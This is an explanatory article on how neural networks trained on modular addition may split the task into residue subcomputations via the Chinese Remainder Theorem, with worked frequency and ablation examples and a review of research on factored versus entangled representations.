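# When neural networks split a task into independent subproblems, and what that predicts about new inputs

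## Background: remainders, frequencies and what it means to split a task

In modular addition, you add two numbers, divide the sum by a fixed number called the modulus, and keep only the remainder. On a clock, eight hours after seven o'clock is three o'clock, because 7 + 8 = 15 and dividing 15 by 12 leaves a remainder of 3. Researchers who study the internal workings of neural networks often use modular addition because they can check every possible input and because mathematicians already know several quite different ways to get the answer.

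Suppose a network has learned to compute (a+b) mod 15, the remainder of a+b after division by 15. Since 15 = 3 × 5, it could do this indirectly, by finding the answer modulo 3 and modulo 5 and then combining the two results. Does the network use this method, and if so, is that enough to predict its output for pairs of numbers that weren't in its training data? The same two questions arise for any network whose task can be split into smaller ones.

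Factoring a task means computing the answer through two or more subcomputations, called parts, that do not need each other's results, and then combining their results. Column addition on paper has one subcomputation per column, but it isn't factored in this sense because the tens column depends on the carry from the units column.

Splitting a task can help a learner handle new inputs because it reduces the number of facts the learner needs. The full table for addition modulo 15 has 15 × 15 = 225 entries, while the tables modulo 3 and modulo 5 have 9 and 25. A learner that has both small tables and a correct rule for combining them can fill in all 225 entries from those 34, including entries for pairs it has not seen.

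### Remainders and the Chinese Remainder Theorem

A number's residue is its remainder after division by a modulus. Two numbers are coprime if they have no common divisor greater than 1, as with 3 and 5. By the Chinese Remainder Theorem (CRT), if a modulus n is a product of coprime factors, a number's residues modulo those factors determine its residue modulo n. The earliest known instance of the theorem is a puzzle in a Chinese manuscript from the 3rd to 5th century. For n = 15, with factors 3 and 5, a small table can list every case.

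| | 0 mod 5 | 1 mod 5 | 2 mod 5 | 3 mod 5 | 4 mod 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mod 3 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| 1 mod 3 | 10 | 1 | 7 | 13 | 4 |
| 2 mod 3 | 5 | 11 | 2 | 8 | 14 |

Every number from 0 to 14 occupies exactly one cell of the table. To add 7 and 11 modulo 15, we can add their residues separately. Modulo 3, the residues are 1 and 2, which add to 0. Modulo 5, they are 2 and 1, which add to 3. The cell in the row for 0 and the column for 3 contains 3, which matches 7 + 11 = 18 = 15 + 3. The formula 10a + 6b modulo 15 can replace the table, where a is the residue modulo 3 and b is the residue modulo 5. Here it gives 0 + 18 = 18, which reduces to 3. The formula works because 10 has residue 1 modulo 3 and 0 modulo 5, while 6 has residue 0 modulo 3 and 1 modulo 5. *Prime Fourier Embeddings* (Hwang, Bae and Lee, 2026) works through 13 + 15 modulo 21 in the same way. The sum has residue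 1 modulo 3 and 0 modulo 7, and 7 is the only number from 0 to 20 with both.

Numbers in the same row of the table share a residue modulo 3, and numbers in the same column share a residue modulo 5. A coset is the set of all numbers modulo n that share a particular residue modulo some divisor of n. So the last step of the calculation intersects the cosets {0, 3, 6, 9, 12} and {3, 8, 13}, whose only common member is 3.

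The factors have to be coprime. Twelve splits into 3 and 4, but not into 2 and 6. Both 0 and 6 have the same residues modulo 2 and modulo 6, so those residues don't determine the original number. A modulus that is prime or a power of a prime, such as 9, doesn't split at all.

### Numbers as points on a circle

A network works with continuous quantities, so it needs a way to represent numbers that puts 14 next to 0. A circle does this if the number x is placed at the point (cos(2πfx/n), sin(2πfx/n)), where the whole number f is the frequency. As x runs from 0 to n−1 and back to 0, the point travels round the circle f times.

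With n = 15 and f = 1, successive numbers are 24 degrees apart. With f = 2 they are 48 degrees apart, and the point goes round twice, but each of the 15 numbers still has its own position. With f = 5 the step is 120 degrees, so the point returns to its start after three steps, and 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12 all land on the same spot. A number's position on the circle at frequency 5 therefore gives only its remainder modulo 3.

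In general, two numbers x and y coincide at frequency f exactly when f(x−y) is a multiple of n. Let g be gcd(f,n), the greatest common divisor of f and n. Then (f/g)(x−y) must be a multiple of n/g, and since f/g and n/g are coprime, x−y itself must be a multiple of n/g. Frequency f therefore distinguishes n/gcd(f,n) classes of numbers. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) uses the same count in its analysis of trained networks. For n = 15, frequency 5 gives residues modulo 3 and frequency 3 gives residues modulo 5, so the two are easy to swap when reading a plot of frequencies.

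Frequencies f and n−f produce the same cosine, so for n = 15 only frequencies 1 to 7 are distinct (frequency 0 is a constant). Frequencies 3 and 6 distinguish five classes, frequency 5 distinguishes three, and 1, 2, 4 and 7 distinguish all fifteen. A network that uses only frequencies sharing a divisor greater than 1 with n has an exact-remainder solution, in which each part computes a true residue. McCracken and colleagues first hypothesized that networks would learn the exact theorem, but arrived at what they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem (aCRT), a solution that combines a few frequencies which need not share such a divisor with n.

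On a circle, addition becomes rotation. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a full turn corresponds to the modulus, so adding angles produces the wrapped-around result automatically. At frequency 5, the number 7 sits at 120 degrees and 11 at 240, which add up to 360 degrees, the place of residue 0 modulo 3. At frequency 3, 7 sits at 144 degrees and 11 at 72, which add up to 216 degrees, the place of residue 3 modulo 5. These are the two residues from the worked example. However, the network has coordinates rather than angles, and for angles A and B, the cosine of A + B is cos A cos B − sin A sin B. Computing this from the separate coordinates takes products as well as sums, so some component of the network has to be nonlinear.

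### The vocabulary of networks

In many of these experiments, the network receives a number such as 7 as an abstract symbol with no numerical value. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, gave every number its own symbol, so the network could learn how the symbols relate only from the equations in the training data. They compare the task to a Sudoku, since training supplies some cells of the operation table and the network has to fill in the rest.

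The network stores an embedding for each symbol, which is a vector, or list of numbers, that training adjusts. Embeddings feed into neurons. A neuron multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds the results, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Activations are the values that neurons and other components produce on a given input. Some networks in this literature are multilayer perceptrons, which contain only layers of neurons. Others are transformers, the design behind large language models, which also have attention heads that move information from one symbol's position to another's. With an input of the form "a b =", heads can move information about a and b to the position of the equals sign, where the network produces its answer.

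The components of a transformer communicate through the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream at each position as the sum of the original embedding and everything earlier layers have added. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear projection and adds its output back. Because the stream has many dimensions, different information can occupy different subspaces, which are sets of directions that need not interact. These subspaces are one place to look for the parts into which a network has split a task.

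The network gives each possible answer a score, called its logit, and outputs the answer with the highest logit. The margin is the gap between the right answer's logit and the highest logit among the wrong answers. Suppose a network adds a and b modulo 15 and scores each candidate c by summing cos(2πf(a+b−c)/15) over f = 3 and f = 5. For 7 + 11, the right answer, 3, scores 2. The next highest scores are about 1.31, for 9 and 12, which both have the correct remainder modulo 3. The margin is therefore about 0.69. Two networks can give the same answer to every input and still have very different margins. When the margin is smaller, less noise or damage is enough to change the answer.

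It matters when we examine a network trained on these tasks, because it may fit its training data long before it generalizes. Power and colleagues trained a small transformer on half the table for division modulo 97. Its accuracy was close to perfect on the training half in under 1,000 steps, but took close to a million steps to get there on the other half. They named this late and often sudden generalization grokking. It doesn't always happen. On x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, their networks memorized the training data and failed on the rest, even when trained on 95% of the table. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, likewise found that networks trained on less than a minimum fraction of the table don't generalize, even after long training.

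In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied what happens inside the network during the delay. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs modulo 113, and accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to near 100% after about 10,000 passes through the data. The mechanism responsible had formed gradually before the jump. If training stops too early, a network may therefore contain partly formed components that can't be detected from its accuracy on new pairs.

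### Three claims that are easy to run together

"The network has split the task" can mean at least three things, each requiring different evidence: the representation is factored, the computation is factored, or the behaviour generalizes compositionally.

*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) defines factored representations for networks that predict sequences generated by several hidden sources. In a factored representation each source has its own subspace, whereas in a joint representation the activations track every combination of the sources. If source i has dᵢ dimensions, the factored form needs the sum of the (dᵢ − 1), and the joint form needs the product of the dᵢ, minus 1. The paper's five sources of three dimensions each therefore need 10 dimensions in factored form and 242 in joint form. By the same count, a residue modulo 3 and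 a residue modulo 5 need 2 + 4 = 6 dimensions separately and 14 jointly. The paper's experiments cover only this geometry.

A network can represent information in separate factors without computing on each factor separately. Later layers may leave some of the information unused. In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, six frequencies had substantial weight in the embedding, but only five played a significant role later in the network. Later layers can also use the information without keeping the factors separate. Hwang and colleagues build the separation into the input, with a fixed block of cosines and sines for each prime, so the representation is factored before training begins. A large enough network could still memorize one answer for each complete pair of inputs, using the residues only to identify the pair. Testing whether the network computes in parts therefore requires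 an intervention on the trained network.

A network generalizes compositionally when it answers correctly on combinations of familiar elements that never occurred together in training. A factored computation does not ensure this, because the network also has to learn how to combine the parts. Suppose the training data leaves out every pair whose sum is 8 modulo 15. The part that computes the sum modulo 3 can still learn its whole table from the other pairs, and so can the part that computes it modulo 5. On 1 + 7 they give the correct remainders, 2 and 3. But 8 was a wrong answer for every training example, so the output weights may have learned to suppress it.

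High accuracy on unseen pairs does not show that a network computes separate residues. The networks of Nanda and colleagues got almost all unseen pairs right with the modulus 113, which is prime, so the CRT offers no split. Detailed evidence about a network's internals, in turn, may not show how it handles new inputs. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 1,024 neurons on the case of 15 = 3 × 5 and found that each neuron settles on a single frequency. They used all 225 pairs for training, so there were no unseen pairs left to test.

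### Four kinds of new input

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different range, combination or rule than the training data. For a network trained on sums modulo 15, OOD inputs cover four different situations, and a split that helps in one may be useless in another.

The mildest kind of new input is a new combination of familiar values. For example, the pair 7 and 11 may be missing from the training data while 7 and 11 each appear in other pairs. Compositional generalization concerns only this case. How hard the test is depends on which pairs are missing. If the network trains on a random 30% of the table, each of the 9 residue pairs modulo 3 will almost certainly appear, and on average only about one of the 25 residue pairs modulo 5 will be absent. Deliberately removing whole residue pairs makes the test much harder.

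When the new inputs contain new values, a number such as 11 never appears in training. If numbers are abstract symbols, training provides no information about where the embedding of 11 belongs among the others, and even a perfect split into subproblems cannot make up for that. Generalization is more likely if the input format encodes the structure. Hwang and colleagues compute their cosines and sines by a fixed formula, so any integer gets a meaningful input, including one outside the training range.

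A new modulus or rule changes the task, for example from addition modulo 15 to addition modulo 21, or to subtraction. Some of what a network learned for modulo 15 may be reusable for modulo 21, since 21 = 3 × 7 and residues modulo 3 are useful for both. But training only on modulo 15 did not require a part for residues modulo 7, and the network's output layer has no symbols for the answers 15 to 20.

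The same rule applies to longer sums, such as a + b + c + d modulo 15. In these sums, errors can build up from term to term, and the training data can differ from the test data in ways that are easy to overlook. Kikuchi, Masuya and colleagues, in *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus*, examine a method that makes long sums learnable by putting extra zeros into the training sequences. This reduces the number of nonzero terms, which creates a mismatch between training and test inputs.

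### The procedure

To establish whether a trained network has factored its task, and what follows for inputs unlike its training data, an investigator can take these steps in order:

1. List the solutions that would fit the training data, and the trace each would leave.
2. Judge which of them the architecture, the data and the training method favour.
3. Look for the parts in the embeddings, neurons and other activations.
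4. Remove or overwrite one part at a time (ablation) and record which behaviour disappears.
5. Compare the network's errors with those that a missing or faulty part would cause.
6. Derive predictions for each kind of new input that could turn out false, and test them.

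## Listing the possible solutions and how each would show itself

The first step of the procedure needs no access to the network. Inspecting the network straight away will probably reveal circles and a few strong frequencies, but several different solutions produce both. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) points out that earlier accounts of modular addition share the same circular embedding for each frequency and differ only in what happens to the two circle positions after attention. A "clock" network adds the two angles, while a "pizza" network averages the two points, which gives a result near the centre of the circle when the inputs are almost opposite each other.

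Which frequencies the network uses is a separate matter, and it determines what kind of parts the network has. Suppose a plot of frequency strengths for n = 15 has three tall bars. If the bars are at 3, 5 and 6, the network may be computing residues modulo 3 and modulo 5, but if they are at 1, 2 and 4, no part of it computes either residue. Both networks can get all 225 sums right, with almost the same margin. An investigator who hadn't already worked out what each solution predicts could easily take either plot as evidence of three parts.

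### Four candidates

The first candidate is a lookup table, which stores a separate answer for each of the 225 pairs, or for 120 if the network treats a + b and b + a as the same input. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) observed this in a network trained on 75% of the pairs modulo 23 and designed so that input order makes no difference. Once it had memorized the training data, it was right on test pairs whose swapped copies were in the training set and wrong on all the others. Its test accuracy of around 70% came entirely from this symmetry, though it could be mistaken for partial generalization. A fair test therefore has to hold out both orders of a pair.

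A single circle can also solve the task, at any frequency coprime to n, but for n = 15 the neighbouring answers are only 24 degrees away. If the right answer scores 1, its neighbours score cos 24°, about 0.91, leaving a margin of 0.09. Which numbers are neighbours depends on the frequency. At frequency 2, the neighbours of 0 are 7 and 8.

McCracken and colleagues rarely found single-frequency solutions, and only at the edge of the range of training settings they searched. Such solutions also do worse on the measure that training minimizes, cross-entropy loss, which shrinks as the right answer's probability approaches 1. When He and colleagues built predictors modulo 23 with 128 neurons each, the average loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.60 with two and 0.029 with four.

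An exact-remainder solution must cover every factor of n, so for n = 15 it needs frequency 5 and at least one of frequencies 3 and 6. McCracken and colleagues describe how to build one by hand. Each chosen frequency that divides n gets one neuron per coset, and a constant offset keeps each neuron inactive unless the answer lies in its coset. Frequency 5 needs three neurons and frequency 3 needs five, so eight are enough.

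The last candidate is a redundant set of frequencies, such as 1, 2 and 4, each coprime to n. It is the simplest case of the aCRT solution. The network still runs separate subcomputations and combines their results, so it has factored the task. But each circle could solve the whole task alone, and the extra frequencies widen the margin.

### How adding votes can replace "and"

Recovering a number from its residues requires a logical "and", because the answer must have the right residue both modulo 3 and modulo 5, but a network's output layer only adds. In the simplest model of the scores, which McCracken and colleagues use, each frequency f adds cos(2πfe/n) to the score of an answer that is off by e, and the network chooses the answer with the highest total.

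A cosine is at most 1, and here it equals 1 only for answers in the same coset as the right one at that frequency. So the sum is largest for answers that lie in the right coset at every frequency, that is, in the intersection of those cosets.

He and colleagues call the combination of many neurons majority voting, but a majority of frequencies isn't enough for an answer to win. In the example below, some answers get a full vote from two of the three frequencies and still lose. The connection with "and" is clearer when the scores are converted into probabilities. This exponentiates the scores and turns their sum into a product, so one poor vote cuts an answer's probability by the same factor however good its other votes are.

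### The case of 15 in full

Each entry in this table is the cosine of 24 × f × e degrees. The rows go up to 7 because an error of 8 is the same as an error of −7.

| Error e | f = 5 | f = 3 | f = 6 | Total for {5, 3, 6} | f = 1 | f = 2 | f = 4 | Total for {1, 2, 4} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **3** | 1 | 1 | 1 | **3** |
| ±1 | −0.50 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −1.00 | 0.91 | 0.67 | −0.10 | **1.48** |
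| ±2 | −0.50 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −1.00 | 0.67 | −0.10 | −0.98 | −0.41 |
| ±3 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.19 |
| ±4 | −0.50 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −1.00 | −0.10 | −0.98 | 0.91 | −0.17 |
| ±5 | −0.50 | 1 | 1 | **1.50** | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −1.50 |
| ±6 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 0.50 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −1.31 |
| ±7 | −0.50 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −1.00 | −0.98 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

The right answer scores 3 in both networks. The highest-scoring wrong answers score 1.50 in the first and about 1.48 in the second, so the margins are 1.50 and about 1.52. We therefore can't distinguish the two networks by accuracy or margin.

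Ablation can show which solution a network uses. Without frequency 5, the first network has only frequencies 3 and 6, which give errors of 0, 5 and −5 the same total, 2. For 7 + 11, the answers 3, 8 and 13 therefore tie. If the network picks among them at random, it is right one time in three, and every error is a multiple of 5. Without frequencies 3 and 6, the answers 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12 tie instead. A random pick is then right one time in five, and every error is a multiple of 3.

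The first network still answers correctly when either frequency 3 or frequency 6 is removed, because the other still gives the residue modulo 5, though the margin falls to 0.69. An investigator who removed one frequency at a time would see wrong answers only after removing frequency 5, and could miss the part of the network that computes the residue modulo 5. It is better to group frequencies by the divisor they share with n and remove a whole group at once.

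In the second network, the right answer still scores strictly highest after any one frequency is removed. Removing frequency 1 or frequency 4 leaves a margin of 0.42, with the highest-scoring wrong answers off by 7 in the first case and by 1 in the second. Removing frequency 2 leaves a margin of 1.19, with answers off by 1 and by 4 tied for second. Even with only one frequency left, the right answer scores highest by 0.09, the same margin as in the single circle.

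The same reasoning works for any modulus n. Let g be the greatest common divisor of n and all the remaining frequencies. The answers whose error is a multiple of n/g tie for first place, and a random choice among them is right one time in g. For frequencies 3 and 6, g is 3, for frequency 5 alone it is 5, and for any subset of {1, 2, 4} it is 1.

A rise in loss after an ablation is weaker evidence than a tie of this kind. Nanda and colleagues found that removing any one of the five important frequencies in their network significantly increased its loss. But because their modulus is prime, any one of the remaining frequencies still distinguishes all the numbers. In the simple model, the loss rises because the margin shrinks, even though no residue is lost. Investigators should therefore record the wrong answers as well as the loss.

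### Too many frequencies

A network can also contain the frequencies of an exact-remainder solution without depending on them. In the network that He and colleagues trained for 15 = 3 × 5, about equal numbers of neurons ended up at each of the seven distinct frequencies. If all seven have equal weight, the right answer scores 7 and every wrong answer scores −0.5, a lead of 7.5. The lead over the closest wrong answer falls to 6 without frequency 5, to 5 without frequencies 3 and 6, and to 3.5 without all three. So seeing frequencies 3, 5 and 6 in a plot is consistent with an exact-remainder solution but doesn't establish that the network uses one.

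A perfect lookup table also contains all seven frequencies. It gives the right answer a score of 1 and every other answer a score of 0, which is the same as summing all seven cosines with equal weights and adding a constant. A frequency analysis of the output scores therefore can't distinguish a fully memorized table from a network that adds on seven circles. The investigator has to look at individual neurons, which follow one frequency each in He and colleagues' network, or test the network on pairs it wasn't trained on.

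### The signatures side by side

The last column of this table assumes that both numbers in an unseen pair appeared in training, each in other pairs.

| Solution | Frequencies | Effect of ablation | Error pattern | Expected result on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | No small set; spread over all of them | Removing a few changes little | No fixed pattern | Failure, except on swapped copies of training pairs |
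| Single circle | One, coprime to n | Removing it leaves only guessing, right 1 time in 15 | Neighbours on the circle, such as ±1 at frequency 1 | Correct, but easily upset because the margin is small |
| Exact-remainder | Only those sharing a divisor with n, such as 5, 3 and 6 | Right 1 time in 3 without 5; 1 time in 5 without 3 and 6 | Multiples of 5 without 5; multiples of 3 without 3 and 6 | Correct if every part has learned the residues involved; otherwise, pairs with the same residues fail together |
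| Redundant set | Several that share no divisor with n, such as 1, 2 and 4 | Still right after any one loss, with a smaller margin | Few errors; under noise, neighbours on the remaining circles | Correct; any failures do not follow residues |

The entry for the lookup table's frequencies is the least certain. Nanda and colleagues reasoned that a memorizing solution should be spread across frequencies, so that removing a few would hardly affect it. But in the network modulo 23, He and colleagues found that by the end of memorization each neuron had begun to develop a single dominant frequency, with noise at the others. So periodic weights can appear in a network that still fails on every truly new pair.

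### What noise and uneven weights would blur

Real networks don't produce exact ties. After frequency 5 is removed, small leftover differences determine which of the three leading answers the network gives, so it may be right more or less than a third of the time. The errors are still multiples of 5, which is a more reliable sign than the accuracy.

Uneven weights don't break the ties either, as long as all the weights are positive, but they change which errors noise causes in an undamaged network. Nanda and colleagues measured weights from about 42 to 67 for their five frequencies. In the network with frequencies 5, 3 and 6, the margin over answers off by 5 is 1.5 times the weight of frequency 5. The margin over answers off by 3 or 6 is 2.5 if frequencies 3 and 6 each have weight 1. If frequency 5 also has weight 1, its margin is smaller, so noise will tend to cause errors that are multiples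 of 5 first. Doubling the weight of frequency 5 raises that margin to 3, which makes multiples of 3 the more likely errors. The errors an undamaged network makes may therefore show only its weaker part.

The weights can also differ from one pair of inputs to the next. In the analysis by He and colleagues, each neuron's contribution includes the factor cos²(πf(a−b)/n), which depends on the difference between the inputs. For 7 + 11 modulo 15, this factor is 0.25 at frequency 5, 0.65 at frequency 3 and 0.10 at frequency 6. When all frequencies are present, false peaks half as high as the true one appear at 2a and 2b. Here they are at 14 and 7, each 4 away from the right answer. This distance always equals the difference between the inputs, so when the inputs differ by 5, the false peaks are 5 away from the right answer and look like the errors caused by a missing residue modulo 3. An investigator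 can check for this by comparing each error with a − b.

Frequency plots also leave out phase, the starting angle of each neuron's wave. He and colleagues built a predictor that used every frequency modulo 23 but restricted the phases to a fifth of the circle. Its loss was 4.82, worse than the 3.14 from giving all 23 answers equal probability. The unwanted terms cancelled and the loss was almost zero when the phases were spread over the full circle.

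Cosines of a + b − c, where c is the candidate answer, explained 95% of the variance in the scores of Nanda and colleagues' network. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) found that they explained only about half the variance in networks trained modulo 31. But in the two networks where Sager and colleagues tested the fitted cosines alone, the cosines classified every held-out pair correctly, so a mediocre fit is weak evidence against a Fourier solution.

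Sager and colleagues also showed that deleting neurons at random is a poor way to identify which solution a network has learned. They equalized the strength of the learning signal to each first-layer neuron, which spread the same periodic computation from the equivalent of about 154 neurons to about 254, out of 256. Test accuracy fell by about two percentage points. Tolerance to random deletion, measured as the average accuracy over all fractions of neurons deleted, rose from 0.68 to 0.78 even though the algorithm had not changed.

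## Judging in advance whether training will produce separate parts

Several solutions can fit the same training data, so an investigator has to estimate which one training probably produced. Researchers disagree about whether training produces separate parts by default. Shai and colleagues trained transformers on sequences generated by several hidden sources and concluded that transformers are biased towards representing each source separately, which they call the factored world hypothesis. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary training tends to split a single concept into disconnected pieces and to mix things that should be separate. The two groups measured different properties of different networks, so both could be right.

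### What a network has to track

Suppose a source has three hidden states, moves between them at random, and emits a symbol at each step. An observer who sees only the symbols can predict as well as possible by keeping a probability for each state and updating it with every new symbol. Shai and colleagues call this list of numbers a predictive vector. Their definition also covers more general sources, whose vectors are not lists of probabilities. Two histories that lead to the same predictive vector have the same probabilities for all future sequences, so a network needs only that vector from the history to predict well.

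Each symbol x has a matrix T⁽ˣ⁾, called a transition operator, whose entries give the probability of moving from one state to another while emitting x. To update the predictive vector after seeing x, the observer multiplies it by T⁽ˣ⁾ and rescales the result to sum to 1. Because the entries sum to 1, any d − 1 of them determine the last, so the vector for a source with d states can be specified with d − 1 numbers.

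When several sources run side by side, an observer could keep a probability for every combination of their states. If source n has dₙ states, there are ∏dₙ probabilities, which must sum to one, so the size of this joint representation is ∏dₙ − 1 free numbers. Two sources with two states each need three.

If the observer's beliefs about the sources are independent, we can represent them with fewer numbers. Say the first source is in state A with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.2. The four joint probabilities are then 0.18, 0.72, 0.02 and 0.08. We can recover all of them by multiplying the separate probabilities, so two numbers are enough. In general, the factored representation needs dₙ − 1 numbers for a source with dₙ states, or Σ(dₙ − 1) in total.

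This only works if the beliefs are still independent after the next observation. Shai and colleagues prove that they are when the sources are conditionally independent, meaning that the operator for each observed token is a tensor product, T⁽ˣ⁾ = T₁⁽ˣ⁾ ⊗ T₂⁽ˣ⁾ ⊗ … . In a tensor product, the entry for moving from the pair of states (s, t) to the pair (s′, t′) is the first matrix's entry for s to s′ times the second matrix's entry for t to t′. Applying such an operator to independent beliefs η₁ and η₂ updates each belief with its own matrix:

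(η₁ ⊗ η₂)(T₁ ⊗ T₂) = η₁T₁ ⊗ η₂T₂.

The sources may still influence one another, provided that the observed tokens account for the influence.

### Five sources behind 433 tokens

To find out which representation networks learn, Shai and colleagues built sequences from five sources. Three have three hidden states and emit one of three sub-tokens at each step. The other two imitate measurements on a small quantum system, also have three-dimensional predictive vectors, and emit one of four sub-tokens at each step. The researchers gave each of the 3³ × 4² = 432 combinations of sub-tokens its own token and added a marker for the start of a sequence, for a total of 433 tokens. The data contains no indication that token 347, for example, stands for five separate events.

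In one experiment, a four-layer transformer learned to predict the next token in sequences of eight. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the network's activations vary most, and the measure was how many of these directions account for 95% of the variance. The count should be 10 for a factored representation and 135 for the joint one, which has 242 dimensions, many of which vary little. The count was about 100 at the start of training and 11 at the end.

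The main transformer's residual stream had only 120 dimensions, too few for the joint representation, so its result alone would mean little. In control experiments, however, a transformer with 480 dimensions also settled near the factored count. Lengthening the sequences to 33 and 101 tokens made no meaningful difference.

The researchers could also read all five predictive vectors from the activations with a linear regression. This is much weaker evidence of separate parts, because the regression would also work on a joint representation, which contains the same information. Reading the residue modulo 3 from a network's activations therefore does not show that the residue has its own subspace.

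The separation begins before the first layer. After training, the embeddings of the 432 tokens varied mainly along 12 directions. Three of the sources have three sub-tokens each, which take two directions per source to tell apart, and the other two have four sub-tokens each, which take three directions per source, for a total of 12.

The output layer may be part of the reason. When the sources are independent, a token's probability is the product of the probabilities of its five sub-tokens, so its logit can be a sum of five terms, one per source. A network that keeps the sources separate can compute each term from one subspace and add the terms. Shai and colleagues did not test this explanation.

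### Checking that the subspaces are separate

Shai and colleagues tested whether each source has its own subspace, since a low total dimension is not enough to show this. In their test, which they call a vary-one analysis, they held the sub-tokens of four sources fixed, let the fifth vary, and subtracted the average activation for each fixed setting, leaving the variation due to the fifth source. They repeated this over many fixed settings and found the main directions of the remaining variation, then did the same for every other source.

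If the five subspaces have no directions in common, their separate dimensions should add up to the dimension of all the vary-one data together. Before training, the sum was far larger than the total. Afterwards the sum was 14 and the total 12, so the subspaces shared few directions. However, the dimensions would also add up if the subspaces met at a narrow angle, so the count alone can't establish that they are orthogonal (at right angles).

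The researchers therefore also measured the angles between each pair of subspaces. Their overlap score is the average squared cosine of these angles, which is 0 when the subspaces are orthogonal and 1 when one lies inside the other. Over training, the score fell markedly for all ten pairs of sources, but only for the first two directions of each source, so the separation is good but not exact. The theory assigns two directions to each source, and the remaining directions carried little variance.

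The same analysis can distinguish two of the candidate solutions for addition modulo 15. The inputs 1, 6 and 11 share a residue modulo 5 but differ modulo 3. In an exact-remainder solution, they occupy three different points on the circle at frequency 5 and a single point on each of the circles at frequencies 3 and 6. The inputs 1, 4, 7, 10 and 13 share a residue modulo 3 but differ modulo 5, so they occupy a single point at frequency 5 and five different points on each of the other two circles. Varying one residue at a time therefore gives two subspaces with an overlap of 0. In a network that uses frequencies 1, 2 and 4, both kinds of variation move the inputs around all three circles, and the overlap is 1.

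Vary-one analysis changes one source while holding the others fixed, so investigators must be able to control the sources. They can do this for residues but rarely for natural text. When the sources depend on each other, holding all but one fixed may also be impossible. Shai and colleagues suggest using the directions found by the linear regression instead.

### When factoring costs accuracy

In another experiment, each source's behaviour depended on what earlier sources in a chain had emitted. This made the sources dependent, but they were still conditionally independent because each token reveals all five sub-tokens. The network again settled at about 10 dimensions.

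A harder test used data that a factored representation cannot fully capture. With probability ε, the researchers replaced a token with a random one. Because the observer doesn't know which tokens are genuine, its beliefs about the sources are no longer independent. Suppose two sources each have two states, and a token would prove, if genuine, that both are in state A. The token is equally likely to be genuine or random, and if it is random, all four combinations of states remain equally likely. The probability that both sources are in A is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625. Taken separately, each source is in A with probability 0.75, and 0.75 × 0.75 is only 0.5625. A network that stores only the two separate probabilities cannot recover the correct value of 0.625.

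The experiments used noise levels (ε) from 0 to 0.5. At every level, the activations collapsed to about 10 dimensions within hundreds of training steps, even though a joint representation would have predicted better. With ε up to 0.05, they stayed near 10 dimensions. At higher levels, they slowly spread into more dimensions and the loss fell further, but the final distribution of variance still looked more like the one predicted for a factored representation than the one predicted for a joint representation.

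Shai and colleagues interpret this as a preference for factoring. It could also happen simply because the separate beliefs provide most of the improvement in prediction, and training makes large improvements before small ones. Under either explanation, a network whose task only approximately splits should look more factored early in training than at the end.

The result carries over only partly to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and carry a summary forward. A simple recurrent network with 32 dimensions needed 10 for 95% of the variance, as the theory predicts, but one with 64 dimensions needed about 16. An LSTM, a more elaborate type of recurrent network, spread out similarly at 32 dimensions. A simple recurrent network with 256 dimensions, enough for the joint representation, still ended up closer to the factored prediction.

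The dimension count is less informative for modular addition. A single circle takes two dimensions and can solve the whole task, while an exact-remainder solution modulo 15 needs at least two circles. Networks rarely use just one circle, so the frequencies they favour must depend on more than saving dimensions.

### The case for tangled representations

Kumar and colleagues call their view the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. A representation is fractured if a network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, and entangled if behaviours that should be independent affect each other. They contrast such representations with a unified factored representation, in which each regularity has one mechanism and independent features are kept separate.

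The evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. A visitor saw 15 images and chose one or more as parents of the next generation. A small neural network produced each image by taking each pixel's position and outputting its colour. An evolutionary algorithm changed both the weights and the wiring from one generation to the next. These networks are useful for research because the image shows a network's output for every input it can receive, and each hidden neuron's activations can be drawn as an image too.

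Kumar and colleagues took a Picbreeder network that draws a skull and converted it into a layered network that computes the same function. They then trained a second network with the same layered architecture to draw the same skull, using gradient descent from random weights. The two images look identical.

The networks are very different inside. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the symmetry appears only at the output, after 12 layers of irregular patterns. Changing a single weight in the evolved network can open the skull's mouth or make it wink, whereas changing one in the trained network distorts the image. The researchers chose the published examples of these changes to show both networks at their best, and they released the full set.

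The trained network still looked disorganized when the researchers used principal component analysis to search for neat features along directions that don't line up with individual neurons, and when they changed its weights along random directions. The evolved network still varied in meaningful ways. They found the same contrast with a butterfly and an apple, and the disorganization persisted in networks built from standard ReLU neurons, which replace negative values with zero.

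A network's accuracy is not a reliable guide to its structure. The two skull networks produce the same outputs across the whole range of inputs, so no test of those outputs could have distinguished them.

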